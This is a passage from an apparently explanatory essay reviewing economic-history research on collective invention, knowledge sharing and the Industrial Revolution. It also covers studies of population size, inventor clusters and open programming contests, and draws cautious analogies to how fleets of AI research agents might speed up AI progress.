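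Von Hippel also interviewed an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others in the industry had told him that it did not trade know-how. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills. It made specialty steels and regarded other specialty producers as its real competitors. Secrecy was normal among those firms, it said, so the minimills' habit of trading did not extend to this closely related industry.

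To explain the difference, von Hippel divides the value of a piece of know-how into two parts. R is what a firm earns from using it even when the trading partner has it too. ΔR is the extra the firm earns by keeping it from that partner. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and that R is $10,000 and ΔR is $4,000.

- If they trade, each has two pieces to use and earns $20,000.
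- If neither shares, each earns $10,000 + $4,000 = $14,000.
- If only one shares, the other earns $24,000 and the one that shared earns $10,000.

Each firm would do best by learning the other's secrets while keeping its own, but that works only until the other firm stops sharing. Over many exchanges, both earn more by trading. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If ΔR is $15,000 instead, two firms that trade still earn $20,000 each, but two that keep their secrets earn $25,000 each, so trading makes no sense. In general, trading pays when R is larger than ΔR.

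Von Hippel thinks most know-how meets that condition, since a competent engineer could rediscover it with some time and money. But ΔR can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely, stopped when their firms were competing for an important government contract, and resumed once one of them had won. Rivals had no time to rediscover anything before the bid, so even a small secret could be very valuable for those few months.

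Von Hippel disagrees with Allen about who receives the information. In collective invention everybody receives it, including firms that have nothing to offer, while know-how trading limits it to people who can offer something in return. Von Hippel points out that the written record would look much the same in either case. Cleveland's firms may have traded their best know-how privately and published it only when it no longer gave them an advantage, or never published it at all.

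That is a fair criticism of evidence from published papers, but it probably applies more to the details of running a furnace than to its height and blast temperature, which consulting engineers had to know and could take to their next client. Von Hippel's own evidence is also limited. It consists of what managers at a few firms in another country said about themselves more than a century later, and he could not check their accounts of their trading. He shows convincingly that rivals can have a selfish reason to help one another, but not that Cleveland's ironmasters excluded anyone. The best test would be whether a newcomer with no results of his own could get the figures he needed. Allen's mention of "potential entrants" implies that he could.

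### Meyer: inventors who are not firms

Allen and von Hippel both base their accounts on firms that want to make a profit. Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, adds people who experiment for other reasons. He examines early personal computers from 1975 to 1985 and American steelmaking from 1866 to 1885, when producers were learning to use Henry Bessemer's process of blowing air through molten iron. In both cases, technical people openly discussed what they were developing and sometimes shared it.

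Meyer describes a common sequence:

1. An invention or a change in the law opens up a new field.
2. Hobbyists and new firms try out practical ways of making something with it.
3. They share their results through a social network.
4. Members of the network create a new industry or change an existing one.
5. If the new firms start to keep their research secret, the network disappears.

He represents this with a search model, in which inventors do not know in advance which designs will work and have to spend time or money to find out. Meyer's version includes independent hobbyists and consultants as well as firms.

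This weakens Allen's link between invention and investment. An ironmaster could not build a blast furnace as a hobby, but a hobbyist could build a computer at home without needing a customer for it. When experiments are that cheap, more enthusiasts do run more experiments, and the number of inventors matters much more than it did in Cleveland. In steelmaking, a Bessemer mill cost at least $80,000, so even the most enthusiastic consultant needed a company to build one. Whether more inventors mean more experiments therefore depends a good deal on what an experiment costs.

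### Bessen and Nuvolari: sharing while the old technique survives

Meyer's sequence ends when firms become secretive. In *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, Bessen and Nuvolari try to explain when that happens. They question an assumption behind Allen's puzzle, that better technology in rivals' hands must reduce the product's price.

A new technique often takes many years to replace an old one. Until then, the firms that use it cannot supply the whole market, perhaps because few people know how to build the machines, so the price has to be high enough to keep the old producers running. In an earlier model of blast furnaces by the economist W. E. G. Salter, the oldest furnaces still in use set the price of iron, and firms with newer furnaces keep the difference in cost as profit.

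Suppose that the old technique costs $90 a ton to run and the new one costs $60, plus $10 a ton for capital in each case. Producers that already have old plant will keep running it at any price above $90. If the price stays near $90, a firm with the new technique makes $90 − $60 − $10 = $20 a ton above the normal return on its capital. If one of these firms then cuts its running cost to $50, its extra profit rises to $30 a ton. It still makes $30 if it tells another firm with the new technique how it did this, because the old producers still set the price.

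Once the new technique has replaced the old one and anyone can adopt it, competition brings the price down to $60 + $10 = $70. A firm that keeps the $50 method secret then makes an extra $10 a ton. If it shares the method with everyone, the price falls to $60 and the extra profit disappears. The same firm may therefore share its methods early on and keep them secret later without any change in its motives.

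The model shows that an inventor can share an improvement without losing profit, but not that sharing increases profit. Bessen and Nuvolari acknowledge that in the simplest version the inventor would earn more by patenting the improvement and licensing it. Free sharing becomes the better choice if licences are expensive to negotiate, or if both firms expect to make many small improvements and to hear about each other's. To explain why firms share, Bessen and Nuvolari still need some of the benefits that Allen and von Hippel describe.

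Bessen and Nuvolari test the idea on Cornish mining and two American industries. The mechanic William Gilmour got a power loom working in New England in 1817. He did not patent it, and he sold another mechanic the drawings for $10. Between 1819 and 1835, the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth on American power looms fell from 15.9 minutes to 8.3, while mechanics visited one another's shops and copied what they saw.

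The Boston Manufacturing Company patented its rival loom but soon found the patents hardly worth the trouble. It could charge a one-time fee of $15 per loom for the right to use its design, while a loom in its own mill made more than $200 a year. From 1817 to 1823 it sold licences worth $8,354 and paid its shareholders $718,000 in dividends, so it made sense for its mechanics to build looms for the company's own use. Mechanics were scarce everywhere, and drawings could not replace them. Gilmour could not get his own loom to run until a weaver who knew English looms showed him how.

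Power looms had completely replaced handlooms for coarse cloth by 1833. Loom patents then rose sharply and free sharing of designs largely ended, which fits the model well.

American Bessemer steel is a less clear example of collective invention. The owners of the American patents combined them in 1866 and licensed them to other companies for a $5,000 fee and a royalty. A licensee received plans for a mill, could train two people at an existing one, and had to open its own works to the patent owners. The leading engineers met often, and one of them, John Fritz, recalled that "what each of us knew was common to all". Between 1867 and 1877, the price of a ton of steel rail, minus the cost of its pig iron, fell from $122 to $27.

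Here "all" meant the companies that had paid for a licence, so the steelmakers' arrangement was more like von Hippel's circle of traders than Allen's open district, although the fee was small compared with the cost of a mill. *Knowledge Sharing among Inventors*, a survey of historical cases, also finds that sharing occurred both with and without patents.

In 1877 the existing mills formed a new pool and stopped admitting members. Bessen and Nuvolari date steel's replacement of iron to roughly this point, but steel had only 57% of the American rail market that year and did not pass 90% until 1883. In their model, the firms could have kept sharing for several more years without losing money. The firms may have foreseen that steel would replace iron, or they may simply have wanted a cartel, since they had already tried to fix production quotas in 1875. Sharing in Cornwall had no clear end either.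 Its mines lost their market to cheaper deposits overseas, and the engine reports continued in a reduced form until 1904.

The fast progress during these episodes doesn't prove that sharing caused it, because a new technique usually has many obvious faults and engineers would have corrected some of them anyway. Bessen and Nuvolari do show that firms kept earning high profits and improving their machines while rivals had access to the same knowledge. In 1881, after more than a decade of steelmaking in the United States, the Edgar Thomson works made a 130% profit on its invested capital.

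Bessen and Nuvolari did not test their explanation on Cleveland, but it could apply there if older, less efficient furnaces kept the price of iron up and something limited how fast newcomers could build modern ones. A shortage of good ore sites or experienced engineers could have had that effect. In the loom and steel industries, the limit was people with the right skills, who took years to train. A company that can copy an expert AI agent would not face that delay. If nothing else held back competitors, AI companies might be able to share knowledge safely for a much shorter time than the makers of looms and rails could.

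## Whether shared knowledge caused the industrial takeoff

The engineers of Cornwall and Cleveland were part of the Industrial Revolution. British industry began to mechanise in about the 1760s, and technology, which had improved slowly and in bursts for most of history, kept improving. If shared knowledge set off this change, the historical case for a speedup from AI agents would rest on more than a few industries. Economic historians disagree about the cause. Some emphasise easier access to knowledge, while others emphasise the combination of high wages and cheap coal, skilled craftsmen, or the new profession of engineering. These explanations can overlap. Joel Mokyr, for example, has argued for both knowledge and craftsmen.

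### Cheaper access to knowledge

*The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr, 2005) traces the takeoff to a seventeenth-century programme named after the philosopher Francis Bacon. Its supporters wanted to collect useful knowledge and apply science to practical problems, and in the eighteenth century they did much of this through societies, journals and encyclopedias.

A discovery is no use to a mechanic who can't find it or understand it. If a library or a lecture lets him learn in a day what would take a year to rediscover, he can spend the rest of the year trying something new. If he then publishes his result, the next person starts further ahead. This kind of sharing is broader than collective invention, because the reader doesn't have to be a competitor and the knowledge doesn't have to be new.

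Several economists have tested whether places with better access to knowledge, or more people who wanted it, developed faster. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) uses subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge. It matches a publisher's list of 7,081 French subscriptions to 193 cities, 85 of which had at least one subscriber.

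Between 1750 and 1850, the cities with subscribers grew by about 67% on average and the others by about 30%. Bigger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size in the same area. The subscriber cities were still roughly 16% to 28% larger by the end of the period. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry began to mechanise, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Neither literacy nor general book sales consistently predicted growth.

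Squicciarini and Voigtländer used an edition of the *Encyclopédie* printed from 1777 to 1779, so towns that were already industrialising might have bought more copies. To check this, they looked at towns that had a scientific society before 1750 and found the same pattern. They treat subscribers as a sign of a local elite interested in science, and do not argue that the *Encyclopédie* itself made towns grow.

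The publisher charged every subscriber the same price, including delivery, so towns with many subscribers had more people who wanted the book, not cheaper access to it. The number of subscribers in a town also mattered, not just whether it had any. If one reader had been enough to spread the knowledge through a town, the others would have added little. The French study is therefore better evidence for the benefit of having many technically curious people than for the benefit of letting them share information more easily.

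*Mind over matter* (Dowey, 2017) describes Britain's scientific societies, libraries, mechanics' institutes and masonic lodges as the world's first infrastructure for commercial research. *The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution* (Galofré-Vilà, 2023) tests a similar idea by comparing counties. Those with more lodges, friendly societies (mutual-aid clubs), libraries and booksellers per person had more patents and more exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851. A one-standard-deviation increase in these networks went with an increase of a third to a half of a standard deviation in invention.

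Galofré-Vilà believes the effect is causal, but industry could also have created the networks, since a prosperous manufacturing town can support more bookshops. The bookseller figures are from 1851, after the patents, so we can't tell from them which came first. Dowey argues that the institutions grew mainly out of the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, which would make reverse causation less of a problem.

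The best test of exchange between people comes from Germany. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, several German rulers set up economic societies to improve the local economy through lectures, prizes and libraries. In *Flow of Ideas*, Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2024) located more than 3,300 members of 15 societies and divided Germany into 2,698 squares 15 kilometres across. In squares with twice the density of members, the number of valuable patents between 1877 and 1914 was 21% higher, and the number of exhibitors at the 1873 World's Fair in Vienna was 16% higher.

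Members may have lived in places that were going to do well anyway. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore used the distance to the town where each society met. People who lived farther away were less likely to join, and the towns do not seem to have been chosen for their industry or schools. This method gave a slightly larger estimate of 25%.

Cinnirella and colleagues also compared about 365,000 pairs of squares. Where two squares had members in the same society, their inventors later patented more similar technologies, by about as much as if a railway had connected them. Squares with members in different societies showed no such similarity. General education or wealth would not easily explain this, so members probably learned from one another. This shows that sharing influenced what people worked on, but it does not show that they invented more. The societies also founded vocational schools,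 and the researchers cannot separate the effects of training from those of conversation and trust.

All of these tests compare places within a country, so they can't show how much sharing added to the country as a whole. If a society attracted an inventor from the next town, its town would gain patents and the other would lose them. French cities also grew mainly by attracting migrants. The results support Mokyr's view that knowledge helped industry develop, but they don't show that easier access to it caused the takeoff.

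### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen, who described collective invention in Cleveland, explains the takeoff differently. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British labour was unusually expensive and coal unusually cheap. Machines that replaced workers or burned coal were therefore worth inventing in Britain before they were elsewhere.

Suppose a machine costs 1,500 pence a year and saves 200 days of work in that time. If workers earn 10 pence a day, the machine saves 2,000 pence in wages and is worth buying. At 5 pence a day, it saves only 1,000 pence and the owner loses money. An inventor in a low-wage country could have the same idea, but would have little reason to spend years getting it to work.

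Allen's best-known evidence is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. He calculated that it was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. Designing it took little scientific knowledge, and a competent carpenter could build one, so its invention may have depended more on demand than on access to ideas.

In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2011), Meisenzahl and Mokyr object that high wages may explain why inventions saved labour but hardly explain why there were so many of them. As with coal in Cornwall, prices seem to have influenced the direction of invention, but people also had to be able to respond to them.

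Within England, the evidence on wages goes against Allen. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared 41 counties and found that the textile industry grew where wages had been low in the 1760s. They estimate an elasticity of −6, so a county with 10% higher wages would have had about a 44% lower share of men working in textiles. Proximity to coal made no clear difference, because early textile machinery made little use of steam.

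This objection is weak because Allen is explaining why a machine was worth inventing in Britain rather than in France. Once it existed, an owner would naturally build the mill where British labour was cheapest. A comparison with France is more damaging to Allen's argument. Kelly and colleagues report that unskilled wages were no lower in France once they allowed for the higher productivity of English workers. If that adjustment is right, English employers were not paying more for the same amount of work, and they had less reason to replace workers than Allen supposes.

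### Skilled craftsmen

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on the people who could make the machines. James Watt wrote that the main obstacle to building steam engines was "always smith-work". Jacques de Vaucanson invented an important type of metalworking lathe in France around 1750, about forty years before similar machines appeared in Britain and America, but nobody in France developed it further.

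Cotton machinery required the same kind of precision. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun thread with metal rollers and gears, created work for watchmakers and instrument makers. One mill's 1799 contents insurance policy valued its machinery, listed as "clockmaker's work", at £950 and the wheels and shafts that supplied the power at £350.

Kelly and colleagues measured skill in each county by counting men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census who worked as mechanics or toolmakers. Most would have trained in the 1790s, and counting them by county of birth avoided crediting a county with men who had moved there for work. In a county with 10% more of these men, the share of men working in textiles in 1831 was about 21% higher. Together with wages and access to markets, skill explained 70% of the variation between counties. Literacy and the number of banks added little.

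A growing textile industry could itself have trained more mechanics. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the mid-eighteenth-century price of a watchmaking apprenticeship, from before the cotton mills, to predict skill in the 1790s. The results hardly changed. They also checked trades such as shoemaking and food processing, where technology was changing little, and found that skill and low wages did not explain where those trades were located.

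The study explains where industry grew, which is easier to measure than where people had new ideas. Still, an inventor could not find out whether a new machine worked without someone to build and repair it. In *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr likewise credits engineers, instrument makers and millwrights with putting inventors' plans into practice, and considers Britain's the best in the world.

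Craftsmen mostly learned as apprentices, by working beside someone who already knew the trade. France had the *Encyclopédie* and a long series of published descriptions of manufacturing, but printed knowledge was evidently not enough, since French employers still hired British mechanics. According to Squicciarini and Voigtländer, more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century and passed on their skills.

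### Professional engineers

In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022) takes up Mokyr's puzzle of why the Industrial Revolution's burst of invention did not fade away like earlier ones. Hanlon argues that it lasted because Britain changed how it produced inventions. In the mid-eighteenth century, most inventors of machines were manufacturers who improved the equipment they used. From about the 1770s, more people specialised in design and invention, and called themselves engineers.

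The same happened with bridges and canals. Parliament put Charles Labelye in charge of building Westminster Bridge, although he had never overseen a large project. By 1800, established engineering firms had completed many projects and trained their own successors.

*Engineers' share of British patents*

| Period | Share |
|---|---|
| Before 1760 | Almost none |
| 1800 to 1810 | About 10% |
| 1840s | 20% |
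| 1860s | Just under 30% |

In Britain, engineers produced more patents per decade than any other type of inventor, and their patents scored better on several measures of quality. They also worked in a wider range of technologies and had more co-inventors. Engineers in France were also more productive than other inventors there, but their numbers did not rise sharply between 1791 and 1843 as they did in Britain, and many of them were British.

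These figures could simply reflect a fashion for the word "engineer". But Hanlon followed individual inventors and found that they became more productive and worked with more people once they began to use the title. This makes a mere change of name less likely, although success may also have encouraged some inventors to adopt the title. Patents probably exaggerate the change too, because a specialist had to sell or license an invention, while a manufacturer could use it secretly in his own factory. However, engineers also became much more common in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which does not depend on patents. By the mid-nineteenth century they made up about a fifth of its entries for science and technology.

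Hanlon adds specialisation to a standard growth model. In the model, when institutions and skills are good enough to support full-time inventors, each inventor becomes more productive and the economy's growth rate rises. Sharing played some part, since engineers worked with others and carried ideas between industries, but the main change was that more people spent their working lives on invention.

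What inventors worked on may have mattered too. Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2023) mapped how technologies were connected and which ones British and French inventors worked on. They concluded that the British inventors' position among these technologies helps explain why technology advanced faster in Britain. If so, a country could gain from having its inventors in the right fields, even without having more inventors.

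### How common was open sharing?

Allen suggested in 1983 that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions in the nineteenth century. Kealey and Ricketts go further in *The contribution good as the foundation of the industrial revolution*, arguing that the Industrial Revolution emerged when research became collective. In their model, only people who contribute to the shared knowledge can use it. This is closer to the trading of knowledge between rivals that von Hippel described than to Allen's district, where knowledge was shared openly.

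Mokyr disagrees. In a passage Nuvolari quotes in *Collective Inventions*, he counts only three well-documented successes of collective invention, in Cleveland, in Cornwall and among English clock and instrument makers. These needed unusual conditions and did not last long, so Mokyr calls the practice "vulnerable and ephemeral".

Most inventions were not patented. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) found no patent for 89% of the British exhibits at the Great Exhibition. But inventors without patents did not necessarily tell anyone how their inventions worked. A manufacturer could exhibit a dye and keep the recipe secret. Better exhibits were also more likely to have a patent.

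Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied 759 skilled mechanics and engineers and found that over 40% never took out a patent. Many relied on secrecy or on being first to market, but many also published their work. According to van Dulken's *Innovators working together* (2016), the historian Anton Howes collected 677 British innovators from 1651 to 1851 and found that at least 83% shared innovation in some way. This measure is broad, since it counts anyone who shared at all, even someone who published one improvement and hid five. Inventors who published or joined societies may also be easier to find in the records, which would inflate the figure.

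None of these studies sorts important inventions into those that were patented, kept secret or given away. Together they suggest that patents covered a minority of inventions and that most well-known inventors shared something. They do not show that competitors usually shared their best results, as the Cornish engineers did.

Nuvolari thinks Mokyr's list is too short and adds other possible cases:

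- steamboats on the western rivers of the United States
- paper-making in Berkshire, Massachusetts
- silk in Lyon
- windmills in the Zaan district of the Netherlands
- bentwood furniture in Vienna

Steamboats on America's western rivers improved quickly through many small changes, but people in towns on those rivers took out only about 40 of the more than 600 steam-engine patents that Americans obtained up to 1847. The historian Louis Hunter suggested that western mechanics may have disliked patents, or that each change may have been too small to be worth patenting. If the changes were too small, the low number of patents is weak evidence of a deliberate policy of openness.

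Nearly all the known cases are also success stories. Suppose 50 industrial districts share their results and 50 do not, and ten in each group prosper. Sharing made no difference, but a historian who looks for examples of sharing among prosperous districts will find ten and may conclude that it works. To measure its effect, the historian would also need to study the 40 districts that shared and stagnated.

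Contemporaries made the same kind of selection. In 1871 the ironmaster Eugene Schneider told a parliamentary committee that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly, while open ones did, citing Middlesbrough, the centre of Cleveland's iron industry. His testimony is useful because he knew both kinds of district, but he chose Middlesbrough because its progress was so remarkable.

Until someone looks for districts that shared freely for years and still made little progress, the known cases can show that rapid progress without secrecy was possible, but not how often sharing produced it. The failed attempts to copy the Cornish engine reports do not fill this gap, because few firms in those places ever shared their figures.

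### What carries over to AI agents

Easy access to knowledge is the part of the historical case that applies most readily to automated AI research. An AI model has learned from a vast number of published papers and programs before a company uses it as a research agent, and it can read a new result in seconds. Dowey suggested in 2017 that easier access to knowledge might speed up innovation in the coming decades. But much of the gain from old knowledge comes during training. After that, agents benefit mainly from one another's new results, which they first have to produce.

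Hanlon's explanation also fits automated AI research fairly well. A company can assign thousands of agents only to research and copy the best ones. In a summary for the Hoover Institution, Hanlon presents the engineers as a limited but useful guide to what might happen if AI changes how people develop technology. However, British engineers were better inventors as well as more numerous, so the comparison holds only if agents match good researchers in judgement.

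Copying an agent does not create a reason to invent, but AI companies already have one, because better models bring in customers and researchers are expensive. Allen's argument is more useful for predicting what the agents would work on. If research labour becomes cheap while computing power stays expensive, companies will have most to gain from discoveries that save computing power, much as Cornish mines gained from saving coal.

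Copying an AI model can supply only some of the skilled craftsmen that AI progress requires. An agent that thinks of a new training method can often write and test the code itself, so in software the inventor and the craftsman may be the same. But no number of copies will produce a chip factory or a power station, or the people who know how to run them. Skilled craftsmen therefore matter most for AI progress that requires new hardware.

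### A "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize to automate all work, reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said it was like "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Mechanical power rose dramatically, but farming, transport, law and finance changed too, and people moved to the cities. Besiroglu thinks very capable AI will likewise be one of many changes that support one another.

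Besiroglu and Erdil expect economic growth to become explosive, but they doubt that better reasoning and more research could cause this by themselves, because new technologies also need supply chains, customers and improvements in other industries.

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy for better engines to raise overall productivity much.

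Patel answered that AI research might be self-reinforcing, because automated researchers could find cheaper ways to run AI models, which would let a company run more researchers and experiments. Besiroglu called this a decent way to think about the problem, but replied that discoveries also become harder to make, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back even a very large number of researchers.

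Hanlon's work offers a better historical reply. Horsepower helped people make and move things, while engineers found new ways to do so. Automated research is more like the rise of engineers than the growth in horsepower. If a new way of inventing helped move Britain onto a faster growth path, another could matter far more than an equally large increase in an ordinary input. Kishtainy also describes AI as probably a new "method of invention".

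The claim about AI research is also narrower than Besiroglu's comparison suggests. AI methods could improve very quickly inside a few companies before farming, law or transport changed much, just as Cornish engines improved while most Lancashire mills kept their old ones. The horsepower comparison is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of sudden economy-wide growth than to forecasts of faster AI research.

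But the rise of the engineer is not a precedent for an intelligence explosion either. Engineers' share of patents took about a century to grow from almost nothing to just under 30%, and engineers depended on craftsmen to build what they designed. In Hanlon's model, the new profession moves the economy from a slow rate of growth to a faster one, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the rate to keep rising.

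## How much group size, proximity and openness speed up invention

Historians can show that shared knowledge and invention often went together, but they can rarely measure how much the sharing added. Other researchers have tried to measure this by comparing populations of different sizes, following inventors who moved to a new city, and running contests under different rules. In many of these studies, larger or better-connected groups did better, but the gains were usually much smaller than the increase in people. In some experiments, closer contact did harm.

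### Population size

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a million years, makes the boldest case that larger populations invent faster. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is then *g* × population, where *g* is each person's contribution, so ten times as many people improve technology ten times as fast. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer, so larger populations should have grown faster.

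World population roughly followed this pattern until about the 1960s, but estimates for the distant past are little more than informed guesses, and other self-reinforcing processes could produce a similar curve. Kremer's comparison of separate regions is more convincing. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas divided the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By about 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But these are only five cases, and the regions also had different crops, animals and climates.

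The anthropologist Joseph Henrich examined Tasmania more closely in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Archaeologists had found bone tools in the island's older sites but not in later ones. Henrich argued that a few thousand isolated people were too few to maintain their most difficult skills. In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original and a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to include a very good one. The model gives:

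Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 8 and β is 1, average skill falls by about 0.5 per generation with 1,000 learners, holds steady with about 1,670, and rises by about 1.8 per generation with 10,000.

In Henrich's model, each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 points, whereas in Kremer's model it makes progress ten times as fast. The models differ because Kremer's inventors each find something new, while Henrich's learners all attempt the same task and only the best result counts. A later simulation, *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), also found that the accumulation of culture grew only with the logarithm of population when everyone could learn from everyone.

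### The dispute over tools

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Judging by those two alone, each tenfold increase in population went with about a doubling in kinds of tools.

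Ten societies are a small sample, and the larger populations may be a result of better fishing gear, which can feed more people. Still, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar relationship among 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does, according to surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). It also quotes a review which found that more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis.

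The Tasmanian case is also in doubt. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review of the archaeology that rejects the idea of a general decline. Tasmanians stopped making some simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes and clothes. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that the models' results depend on how complexity is defined. Population mattered much less under Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how the parts of a thing interact.

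Laboratory experiments avoid reverse causation because the researcher chooses the size of each group. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Larger groups developed more effective designs (Science News, *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*). But the students started with a design that worked, so the experiment partly measured how well groups preserved a skill rather than how fast they invented.

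An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive generations of participants built planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Those who learned from more people saw more varied and better planes, but flight distances improved only in the chains where each participant learned from one person, and by about as much as when people worked alone. The researchers suspect that seeing more planes overloaded participants' working memory and made them copy less selectively, although the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results.

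The evidence favours some effect of population, but it is a poor guide to the speed of research because most of the field studies count tools that societies accumulated over centuries. Part of the benefit also comes from keeping existing technologies. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) explains that small groups are more likely to lose a technology because fewer people know each tool. An AI company can avoid that kind of loss by keeping backups, however many agents it runs.

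### Inventors in large technology clusters

Modern patent records measure the effect of working near other inventors more directly. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2019) uses American patents filed between 1971 and 2007, and the version published in 2021 covers 109,846 inventors. The paper defines a cluster as the inventors in one research field in one city. It compares each inventor's output in clusters of different sizes, so the results do not simply reflect better inventors living in bigger clusters.

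Moretti estimates an elasticity of 0.0662 between the size of a cluster and the number of patents each inventor produces in a year. At that elasticity, inventors in a cluster ten times as large produce about 16% more patents each (10^0.0662 = 1.16), with a statistical uncertainty range of about 9% to 24%. Doubling each inventor's output would take a cluster about 35,000 times as large, which is far beyond anything in the data.

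A cluster with ten times as many equally good inventors, each 16% more productive, would obtain 11.6 times as many patents in total. Nearly all of that increase comes from having more inventors rather than from their proximity. Moretti also calculates that if inventors in every field were spread evenly across American cities, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents.

Moretti found that inventors' output rose after a move to a cluster such as Silicon Valley, but not in the years before it. This makes it less likely that they moved just as their careers were taking off and would have produced more anyway. He also estimated the effect using changes in a cluster's size predicted from its firms' expansion in other cities, which should have little to do with local inventors' prospects, and the result was statistically similar.

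Kodak's decline gives a separate test. Kodak employed more than half the inventors in Rochester, New York, until digital photography destroyed its main business. Between 1996 and 2007, the city's cluster shrank by 49% relative to clusters in other cities. The output of Rochester inventors who worked outside both Kodak and photography fell by about a fifth.

The average elasticity predicts a fall of only about 4%. Kodak's collapse may have harmed other inventors in ways that had little to do with conversation, for example by driving away suppliers and investors. Rochester is therefore good evidence that a local collapse hurts inventors, but it probably overstates the value of having colleagues nearby.

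Patents are also an imperfect measure, since firms in a crowded field may patent more to protect themselves from rivals. But later citations of the inventors' patents also rose, which suggests that the extra patents were not all trivial. Some studies find no benefit from nearby colleagues. Fabian Waldinger (2012) found that when the Nazi government dismissed leading scientists from German universities, the colleagues who remained did not become less productive.

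It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from shared knowledge. Inventors who moved to larger clusters cited more patents, especially local ones, so they probably learned from their neighbours. But a large cluster also makes it easier for an inventor to find a suitable employer, which doesn't depend on sharing results.

### Sharing during a contest or only at its end

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week programming contest on the platform TopCoder to isolate the effect of openness (*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*). They randomly divided 733 people into three groups and gave them a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately. An automatic test scored each submission.

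In the closed group, participants could see one another's scores but not one another's code until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could read and reuse each program as soon as someone submitted it. A mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. The closed group's money went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the five best and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

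*Results of the programming contest*

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program from fewer than a third as many submissions. Its members reused one another's work heavily. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 also looked at others' code, and they examined 34 programs each on average. Four-fifths of all viewings were in the first week. The leading programs improved together, as each new one built on those before it.

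Openness also reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did submitted about three programs each and reported working 10 hours on average, compared with seven programs and 14 hours in the closed group. Economists expect this loss of effort when rivals can immediately copy a good idea. The typical participant in the open group did not score higher, so openness mainly benefited those near the top.

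The study's main weakness is that it tested each rule on only one group. One exceptional programmer could have raised the open group's best score, and nobody can tell how much the result would have varied in a second contest. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because its participation, submissions and best score all fell between those of the other two groups. The open group's smaller prizes for the best programs may also explain some of its lower effort.

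The evidence that openness narrowed the search is less clear than the table suggests. A group that submits 99 programs will usually try fewer approaches than one that submits 319, even if nobody copies. A better comparison is the concentration of submissions, which was equivalent to an even split among about seven approaches in the open group and about ten in the closed group. Every program in the open group also used an approach with above-average potential, so some of the lost variety was poor ideas.

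Boudreau and Lakhani warn that open sharing will not always produce the better result. It did here, on a problem where participants could keep improving a promising approach. If the best early approach had led to a dead end, the closed group's wider search might have found a better solution.

Copies of one AI model would not need prizes to keep working, but they could still end up exploring fewer approaches, because it can make sense for each copy to imitate a leader even when none of them is competing for money.

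### When everyone copies the early leader

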